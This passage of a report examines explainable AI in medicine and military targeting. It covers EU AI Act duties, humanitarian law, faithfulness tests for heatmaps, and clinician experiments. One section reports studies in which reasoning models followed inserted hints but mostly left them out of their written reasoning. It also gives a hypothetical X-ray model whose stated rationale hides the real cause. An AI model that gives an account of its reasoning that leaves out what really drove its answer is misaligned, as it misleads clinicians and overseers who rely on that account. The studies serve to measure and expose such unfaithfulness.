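The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems, and three of its articles are relevant to explanations. Medical AI can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Annex III of the Act also lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

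*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, by what metrics, and what could reduce its accuracy. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The instructions must be complete and correct, but this duty does not extend to the reasons the system displays for its advice on a particular patient.

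*Article 14* requires providers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. In an urgent decision, the power to override helps only if the user has some sign that the particular output is wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also find that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in the manual may make a doctor aware that people overtrust machines, but it does not change a hospital's decision to have one doctor cover forty patients at night.

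*Article 86* requires deployers to explain certain decisions to the people affected. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A patient whom an emergency triage system placed at the back of the queue might use this right, but a patient treated after an alert from an ordinary medical device could do so only if the device also fell under Annex III. The explanation comes too late to change either patient's treatment. It also concerns the hospital's decision, which the hospital could describe accurately without knowing how the model reached its score.

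The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported that day in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
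| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company that wants to know what "sufficiently transparent" means for a sepsis alert therefore has no finished European standard to follow.

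It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a hospital could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that the right therefore doesn't yet apply to any system.

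The duties on medical devices may also shrink before they take effect. The Omnibus added a provision, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the sectors affected. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. If it limits the articles for medical devices, device law would have to provide the equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed changes to the device regulations, in a draft of 16 December 2025.

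*Article 2* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". EU legislators reasoned in *Recital 24* that public international law is the more appropriate framework. The Act would still cover triage software sold to both an army field hospital and a civilian hospital, because of the civilian sale. It does not cover a system built only to select targets, so any limits on that system have to come from the law of war.

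### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, restricts attacks through three main principles. Distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but protects civilians, unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians.

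Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a commander cannot apply these rules properly without understanding the basis of an AI recommendation. Secrecy and lack of technical training make military AI hard to understand, but he thinks the greatest obstacle is that a neural network may carry out millions of operations in a way so unlike human thought that tracing them would not produce a reason a person could follow.

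Sullivan accepts that software may do well at distinction, or telling combatants from civilians, because it can find patterns in more data than people can read. Distinction is harder when civilians may have joined the fighting. The US Navy's legal handbook gives no fixed definition of direct participation and tells combatants to make "an honest determination" from the relevant facts available at the time. If a system labels a man on a roof as a spotter for a mortar crew, a commander who sees only the label has no facts on which to base that determination and can only accept or reject the system's conclusion.

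Proportionality requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Software may estimate civilian deaths well, but the value of destroying a bridge can change within an hour if the enemy takes another road. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and Canada's that the commander must have an honest and reasonable expectation about what the attack will contribute. If the system only recommends a strike, the commander cannot tell what values it assigned to destroying the bridge or to the lives of the people beside it. Sullivan adds that nobody can assess such a judgment in real time, and that assessing it afterwards is only slightly easier.

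On precautions, he argues that it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information led the system to select it and how the system weighed that information. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Lawyers have read this as a duty to stay aware of the situation at all times, including changes since the system made its assessment.

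The first argument against Sullivan is that the law he quotes requires reasonable judgment and feasible verification but does not mention explainable software. Commanders have long acted on radar tracks, intercepted messages and informants' reports without knowing exactly how the equipment or the analyst reached a conclusion. If a drone camera shows the man on the roof directing mortar fire, the commander has verified the target and does not need to know why the software flagged him.

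This reply works for facts that someone can confirm independently. The commander needs true information about the target, so an explanation that lists the evidence must be correct. Whether the list is faithful matters less, as long as the evidence is sufficient without the model. Sullivan's argument is more convincing when the commander has only the output, or when the software has already weighed civilian lives against military advantage. In those cases, an unfaithful explanation would give the commander a false account of a judgment that the law assigns to a person.

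Time pressure has opposite effects under the two bodies of law. FDA reasons that when a clinician cannot check the software's advice, the software needs more outside scrutiny beforehand. In war, a commander with less time can feasibly verify less, so the law requires less of the commander at the moment of decision. Additional Protocol I does require states to review whether new weapons are lawful before using them, but each state conducts its own review and need not publish it. Lawyers also dispute how far this duty covers software that only recommends targets.

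Some of the time pressure is also the military's own choice. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe a 72-hour American planning cycle for air attacks. They suggest that AI could greatly shorten the cycle and make air power more responsive, but they also expect new risks that commanders would have to address. Planners who cut three days to three hours could take more time to check, unlike a ship's crew facing a missile, so it would be hard for them to argue that verification was not feasible.

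False explanations create a further difficulty because the law judges commanders on the information available to them at the time. In the invented air-defence case, the display indicated that the aircraft was descending towards the crew when it was climbing. A court might find that the crew acted reasonably on that information. The false explanation would then have helped both to cause the deaths and to excuse the people who fired. Sullivan observes that the legality of an attack often depends on whether the reason given for it is true. An inquiry would also have to examine who tested and approved the tracking software, and the three targeting rules give little guidance on that.

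### From explainability to auditability

In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme on explainable AI, which it called essential if soldiers were to "appropriately trust" their machine partners. NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021. One of the strategy's principles, "Explainability and Traceability", is that military AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan notes that NATO reaffirmed its principles when it revised the strategy in 2024 but set no goals for achieving explainability.

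The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, is narrower. Its signatories commit to developing military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent and auditable", but the declaration does not mention explainability. An auditor could therefore inspect the training data and test records of a targeting system that gives its operator no reasons.

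Sullivan regards this as a retreat because it covers how people built the model but not why the model produced a given output. The loss may be smaller than he suggests for an operator with ninety seconds, and good records still help testers before deployment and investigators afterwards. The Declaration also calls for training personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, much as Wood recommends. But it gives up any expectation that the commander can see the basis of the recommendation before ordering the strike, and Sullivan's argument depends on that expectation.

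American policy now puts more weight on speed. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI that, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to overcome bureaucratic barriers to data. They describe the department's wider goal as rapid and effective adoption. Better data could make explanations more accurate, for example by replacing an old record of what a building contains. But access to data does not show whether a stated reason is true, and faster adoption leaves less time to test it. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot, while AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. A person could still make that final decision without having time to examine the AI's reason.

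### Which texts bind

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cures Act criteria | Binding US statute | A basis that clinicians can review, as a condition of exemption |
| FDA guidance | Not binding | Plain descriptions of inputs, methods and test results |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | Interpretable output, accuracy figures for the system, human oversight |
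| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, with unclear practical effect for now | An account of the AI's role and the decision's main elements |
| Distinction, proportionality, precautions | Binding international law | Reasonable judgment and feasible verification |
| NATO principle | Political commitment | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Transparent and auditable development |
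| Memorandum of 9 January 2026 | Internal direction to the US defence department | Access to data for AI |

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as rules that bind its forces.

The FDA guidance, the three articles of the AI Act and the targeting rules set no measurable standard for the accuracy of explanations. NATO's principle and the Declaration's wording are looser still. Article 13 comes closest because it requires providers to report accuracy and the metrics behind it, but those figures cover the system's output, not its explanations. A provider could report that a sepsis model is right in 90 percent of cases without reporting how often the model's listed reasons are the ones that raised the score. Regulators would need an agreed way to measure this faithfulness before they could require such a figure.

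## Tests of whether explanations match the model's reasoning

Researchers can test faithfulness without users. They change something in the model or its input, then check whether the output and the explanation change together. These tests can rule out many unfaithful explanations, but they cannot prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Scrambling the model

A tester makes a heatmap from a trained network, replaces some of the network's learned weights with random numbers, and makes a new heatmap of the same image. Testers usually replace the weights in the layer nearest the output first and work backwards. The scrambled network can no longer diagnose anything, so a heatmap that reflects its reasoning should change. If the heatmap stays the same, it probably traces edges and shapes in the image and would look much the same for any network.

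*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to eight heatmap methods, using networks that detected pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). A method passed if scrambling changed its maps at least as much as maps of two different patients differ. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM, which weights the image features a network has detected by how sensitive the network's output is to them, passed on both.

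Newer methods can fail too. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) scrambled only the final layer of a network that identifies brain tumours on MRI scans. They then scored how closely each method's new heatmaps resembled its old ones, where 1 means the same pattern. Eigen-CAM scored 1.000 and LayerCAM 0.920, so their maps hardly depended on the part of the network that chooses the diagnosis. Grad-CAM's maps changed more, scoring 0.330.

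Passing this test proves little, because a method that coloured the image at random would also pass.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

In another common test, radiologists outline the disease and researchers measure how well the heatmap overlaps with the outline. Arun and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a map covers the marked area and little else. On pneumonia, the eight heatmap methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate the disease scored 0.596. They also averaged the boxes that radiologists had drawn on other patients' images and used that average as the map for every new patient. It scored 0.465, better than seven of the eight methods, although it contained no information about the patient or the model.

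*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with people at locating findings on X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined the same findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6 percent worse than the second group's. The gap was largest for small, multiple or irregularly shaped findings. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the hottest point on its map fell on the device only 36 percent of the time.

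Saporta and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether the heatmap or the model causes such misses. A network might recognise that a patient has a breathing tube from the strap that holds it. A map that highlighted the strap would then be faithful to the network's reasoning but score badly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest a similar problem with gliomas, brain tumours with blurred edges, because their network may have used swelling outside the marked area.

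Maps can also be too coarse. The deepest layer of the brain-scan network divides the image into 8 by 8 cells, and an average pituitary tumour fills less than one cell. The table shows how often each method's hottest point fell inside the tumour, for pituitary tumours and for meningiomas, which are larger and have sharp edges.

| Heatmap method | Similarity after scrambling (lower is better) | Hottest point inside a meningioma | Hottest point inside a pituitary tumour |
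|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 23.3% | 6.0% |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 55.7% | 5.7% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 | 75.1% | 27.7% |

LayerCAM finds tumours better than the other established methods in the table, but its map barely changes when the network loses its ability to classify. A radiologist would probably prefer it to Grad-CAM, whose map depends far more on what the network has learned. Arun and colleagues found that, on pneumonia, two of the methods they tested matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network had random weights than after training. Overlap with a radiologist's marking therefore measures how plausible a map looks more than how faithfully it reflects the network's reasoning.

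Some developers report much better overlap for their own systems. *HybridCATNet* reports an average overlap of 0.812 out of 1 between Grad-CAM maps and the areas that radiologists marked for pneumonia. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 percent matched the expected area at least partly, while 9 percent showed attention to artefacts in the image. The review covered only X-rays that the system had classified correctly, so it did not test heatmaps that accompany wrong advice.

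Arun and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design on the same pneumothorax images and compared their heatmaps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the most consistent heatmap method scored 0.643 and the least consistent 0.176. As with the three dementia networks in the first section, each map may still have described its own network accurately. But if a hospital installs a retrained version of its software, the heatmaps for familiar kinds of cases could look different from those its doctors are used to, even if the diagnoses are as accurate as before.

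### Removing what the explanation highlights

If a heatmap is faithful, deleting the area it highlights should change the model's output. A tester removes the 5 percent of small image patches that the map highlights most strongly, reruns the model and records its confidence in the diagnosis, then repeats this with the next 5 percent, and so on. The faster confidence falls, the better the map shows what the model used. For comparison, the tester also removes patches in random order. Some researchers run the test in reverse, restoring the highlighted patches to an empty image to see how quickly confidence recovers.

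The main difficulty is deciding what to put in place of a removed patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as normal, benign or malignant. Each score was the network's average confidence, where lower is better. When the researchers filled the removed patches with black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than random removal at 0.355. The network had never seen scans with black squares, so its confidence fell sharply regardless of where the squares were. When the researchers instead blocked the network from using the removed patches, the same heatmaps looked fairly good, scoring 0.336 against 0.512 for random removal.

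The ranking of the methods also changed with how patches were removed. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random removal when black squares replaced the patches, but clearly better than random when the network ignored them. Poolpol and colleagues consider the test more reliable when the network ignores the patches. Their network was right only 57 percent of the time, and they do not know whether the same methods would do best on a more accurate one.

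This choice lets developers report the most flattering result. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' multi-layer method ranked first when they restored patches but did worse than most rivals when they removed them. They argue that removal is less trustworthy on medical images because it creates unnatural scans, and they may well be right. But a regulator who wanted a faithfulness figure would have to specify the test in detail, including the fill, before seeing the results.

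*MedicalPatchNet* reduces the need for such tests by classifying each patch of a chest X-ray separately and then combining the results, so its map shows how much each patch contributed to the output. The map does not show which features within a patch led to its classification. On a standard measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, it scored 0.907 across ten findings, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. This result supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, at least for chest X-rays.

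### Changing one fact in the question

Testers can check a language model's written rationales by asking it the same question twice, adding a cue the second time that should not affect the answer. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, a faithful rationale should mention the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that changed their answers. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The hints included a remark by the user and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

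*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on medicine with three models that newer ones have since surpassed. It added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", when B was wrong, to 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
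| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A user who types a hint presumably wants the model to consider it, so following it is not always a fault. The danger is that the model's explanation may leave the hint out. Suppose a triage nurse writes "probably anxiety" in the notes of a man with chest pain. The model rates him low priority because of the remark, but its explanation cites his age and normal pulse. The doctor then believes the software has independently confirmed the nurse's guess. Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions of hints by searching for key phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. Claude was more open about the hints than the other models but followed wrong ones about as often, so its openness did not make it more accurate.

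Another cue that had misled older models had little effect on these. Afolabi and colleagues gave them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B in only 1 or 2 percent of cases.

How often a model discloses one kind of cue doesn't reliably predict how often it discloses another. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A hospital that tested its software only with misleading hints might conclude that the software's explanations were highly faithful, even if they rarely disclosed helpful hints.

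### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

Testers can also start with the reasons a model gives. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer.

That figure does not mean that 90 percent of the reasons were false. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, a model may use all three and still diagnose pneumonia when any one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives a lower limit. Their report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them is misleading, because they measured harm as a share of the questions a model had answered correctly and improvement as a share of the few it had answered wrongly. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to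 5 points.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed a clinical fact in medical questions, for example by reversing a symptom's severity, negating a finding or altering the patient's age or sex. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 mostly small models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the rationale nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9 percent of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 26 to 96 percent.

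This mostly measures inattention, although Xu and colleagues treat it as a measure of unfaithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so the models were usually right to keep it. A rationale that did not mention the patient's age may have been faithful if the model did not use age to reach its answer. The mountain sickness rationale, however, was wrong because it described a condition that the question no longer mentioned.

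Another of their results is better evidence of unfaithfulness. They deleted steps from the written reasoning or replaced a decisive word, then had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models did equally well when they answered without writing any reasoning. The answers therefore did not seem to depend much on the text, although the models could still see the question and may have solved it from scratch.

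The evidence on medical rationales is still limited. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and notes that the Afolabi study was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Real patients' records are longer, contain contradictions and come without a list of answers. The tests also don't always cover the text that users read. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the model's full reasoning and display a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model. The summary can be false even if the reasoning behind it was faithful.

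### An X-ray model that reads the hospital's marker

In a hypothetical case, Hospital A prints a small letter A in the corner of every X-ray. Its patients are sicker than Hospital B's, so the letter often appeared on training images that showed pneumonia, and the model learned to use the letter to predict pneumonia. For one patient, the model gives a 91 percent chance of pneumonia, with the rationale "patchy shadowing in the lower right lung". A radiologist who looks there sees a faint shadow and agrees.

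Comparing the rationale with a radiologist's marking would not reveal the problem, because it names a sensible place. Scrambling the weights would not help either, since the output and the rationale would both turn to nonsense. A tester has to edit the image:

| Image | Pneumonia score | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A patient, unaltered | 91% | Shadowing in the lower right lung |
| Lower right lung replaced with healthy tissue | 87% | Shadowing in the lower right lung |
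| Letter A replaced with plain background | 38% | No clear abnormality |
| Plain patch of the same size replaced in another corner | 90% | Shadowing in the lower right lung |
| Healthy Hospital B patient, unaltered | 8% | No clear abnormality |
| Same Hospital B patient with the letter A added | 64% | Shadowing in the lower right lung |

Replacing the lung, the area cited in the rationale, hardly changes the score, so the rationale is false. Removing the letter lowers the score, which shows that the letter was the real cause. Patching the other corner shows that not every edit has this effect. Adding the letter to a healthy patient's image confirms the cause and shows that the model will report a nonexistent finding as the reason for its score.

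The tester can discover that the rationale is false without suspecting that the letter is the true cause. Finding that cause takes more work, such as replacing each small square of the image in turn. Similarly, for the sepsis alert in the first section, a tester who lowered the recorded heart rate would see the score barely change, but might have to vary two hundred inputs before discovering the effect of the blood-culture order.

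A faithful explanation can also describe bad reasoning. If the developers changed the rationale to "the letter A raised this score", it would pass the tests, but the model would still be unfit for use. The air-defence display would also pass, because testers couldn't discover by testing the model that the altitude readings belonged to another aircraft. They would have to check the display against independent tracking data. None of the studies described here used military imagery or sensor data, so their failure rates can't be assumed to hold for targeting systems.

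### How long explanations take to compute

Some heatmaps take about a second. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues timed several methods on a single Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre chip, including the time the network needed to process the scan:

| Heatmap method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.94 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.0 |
| Score-CAM | 7.5 |

Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network again for each of the many features it weighs. LIME also has to run the model many times, on altered copies of the input. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and RISE, which also repeat their calculations, among the methods that take much longer than simple ones. Timings depend on the network and hardware, and the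 researchers say the Eigen-CAM implementation they timed could be faster.

Computing time is a minor obstacle for the quicker methods, even in an emergency. The written rationales in the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues took readers far more time than Grad-CAM takes to run.

Software could test a heatmap before displaying it. Removing patches in steps of 5 percent takes 20 further runs of the network, which would add less than 20 seconds at the speeds in the table, or less still if the chip processed several copies of the image at once. A radiologist reading a routine scan could wait that long, but an air-defence crew with ninety seconds could hardly spare the time.

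## Experiments with heatmaps shown to clinicians

The tests in the previous section did not involve clinicians, who may ignore a faithful heatmap or believe a meaningless one. In the main experiments with hospital clinicians and neurosurgeons, heatmaps added little to the advice they came with. They did not clearly make wrong advice more harmful, but they did not reliably help clinicians notice the errors either.

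### The Michigan study of a biased model

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each worked through up to nine online cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The clinicians saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, had caused the respiratory failure.

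Two cases had no AI estimates and served as a baseline. Six included an AI model's estimates for the three conditions. The model was normal in three of these cases and deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the estimates, while the other 231 saw the estimates alone.

The trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. The first always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the estimates for the other two conditions were normal.

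| AI model | Heatmap | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.0% | | |
| Normal | No | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Normal | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points when they saw the biased advice without heatmaps and 9.1 points when they saw it with heatmaps, so the loss came from the advice. The effect of the heatmaps is the difference between the last two rows. Jabbour and colleagues estimate it as a gain of 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), which may be due to chance. With the normal model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could also be due to chance.

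The interval includes a recovery of more than half the lost accuracy as well as a small further loss, so the study does not show that heatmaps are useless, but it does make a full recovery unlikely. In the decision rule from the section on standards, l would be slightly negative here, which favours showing the heatmap, but it could be as high as 2.7 points.

### Heatmaps that gave the error away

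The researchers made the model's bias easy to spot in its heatmaps. For the pneumonia version, they trained a model to predict a patient's age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In one example, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the flaw obvious and had expected clinicians who saw it to stop relying on the model.

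These heatmaps were roughly faithful, since the model was responding to signs of age. Because they showed the model's bad reasoning, clinicians had a better chance of catching the error than if a false heatmap had highlighted a plausible patch of lung. The study did not test false heatmaps of this kind, so its result is probably close to a best case for heatmaps as a safeguard.

One reason so few clinicians benefited is that a heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found there. A doctor who sees highlighted ribs has to work out that the model is estimating age, or at least that it is not using the lungs. Doctors may also have good reason to overlook an odd heatmap, because in the study by Saporta and colleagues the hottest point often missed tubes and pacemakers that the network had correctly detected.

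Inexperience could be another cause. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and fewer than a third had used decision support tools. Training might help, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

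The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, which fits the design because each biased model was built to overdiagnose one condition. The result may not apply to a model that misses disease, because the doctor would then have to find the disease without a prompt.

### Wrong advice without an explanation

Wrong advice can mislead experts even when it comes with no reasons. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with mammograms, using an AI that suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, but he treats the finding as preliminary because it comes from a single simulated reading experiment.

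*Do as AI say* found a similar effect with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Physicians made significantly worse diagnoses after inaccurate advice, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but as a group they still made worse diagnoses when the advice was inaccurate.

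Another mammography experiment tested whether heatmaps can prevent this. In the experiment, described by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with AI suggestions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced their overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The explanations were designed by hand, so the experiment tested their format rather than any particular algorithm. The result agrees with the Michigan study's, although the specialty was different and the participants interpret images professionally.

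### A box on the X-ray or a similar X-ray

Some explanations can still help more than others when the advice is right. In 2024 the journal of the Radiological Society of North America published an experiment with 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

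One group of physicians got local explanations, which point to the part of the patient's image that supposedly led to the advice. They saw a box drawn on the X-ray, which is similar to a heatmap but simpler. The other group got global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. They saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

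| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a similar X-ray | Difference (points) | Approximate 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | +7.5 | +4 to +11 |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 | −11 to +6 |

The intervals come from a rough calculation that treats every diagnosis as independent. The researchers' own analysis, which accounts for each physician giving several answers, leads to the same conclusions. Boxes clearly led to better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), so the experiment does not show that boxes made physicians more likely to accept errors. It does not rule this out either, because each physician saw only two wrong recommendations.

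When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64 percent of physicians shown a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46 percent of those shown a similar X-ray from another patient. A fracture is small, and the box shows physicians where to check for it, whereas another patient's X-ray doesn't help much with finding it.

Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when it came with a box than when it came with a similar X-ray. They took an average of 19.0 seconds with a box and 22.7 with a similar X-ray when the advice was right, and 19.6 and 23.5 seconds when it was wrong. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure of "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. It was higher with boxes, even for wrong advice. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned in RSNA's announcement against relying too much on the computer. But the measure can't separate trust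 from ease of reading. People can take in one marked image faster than they can compare two, so physicians who were faster with boxes did not necessarily check less.

When the advice was right, boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the AI's reported confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. The result for non-radiologists could matter in an emergency department at night, when a radiologist may not be available. However, the researchers drew more precise boxes for high-confidence advice, so the added precision may have helped as much as the confidence figure did.

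The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the boxes helped or the similar X-rays hindered. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* partly addresses this question. In that study all the advice was correct, and physicians were most accurate when it was labelled as AI advice and came with an annotation on the image. Physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably. Together the two studies make a fair case for marking the location of a finding when the advice is right, but neither can show that the marks are safe when the advice is wrong.

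In the 2024 experiment, three radiologists made all the boxes and comparison images by hand. The explanations were neither faithful nor unfaithful, because there was no model reasoning for them to describe. Real heatmaps were often less precise than a radiologist's box in the comparisons in the previous section, so they may help less.

### Neurosurgeons with a faithful heatmap

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used a real model and chose its heatmap method with unusual care. They compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the model's decisions most truthfully. SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image.

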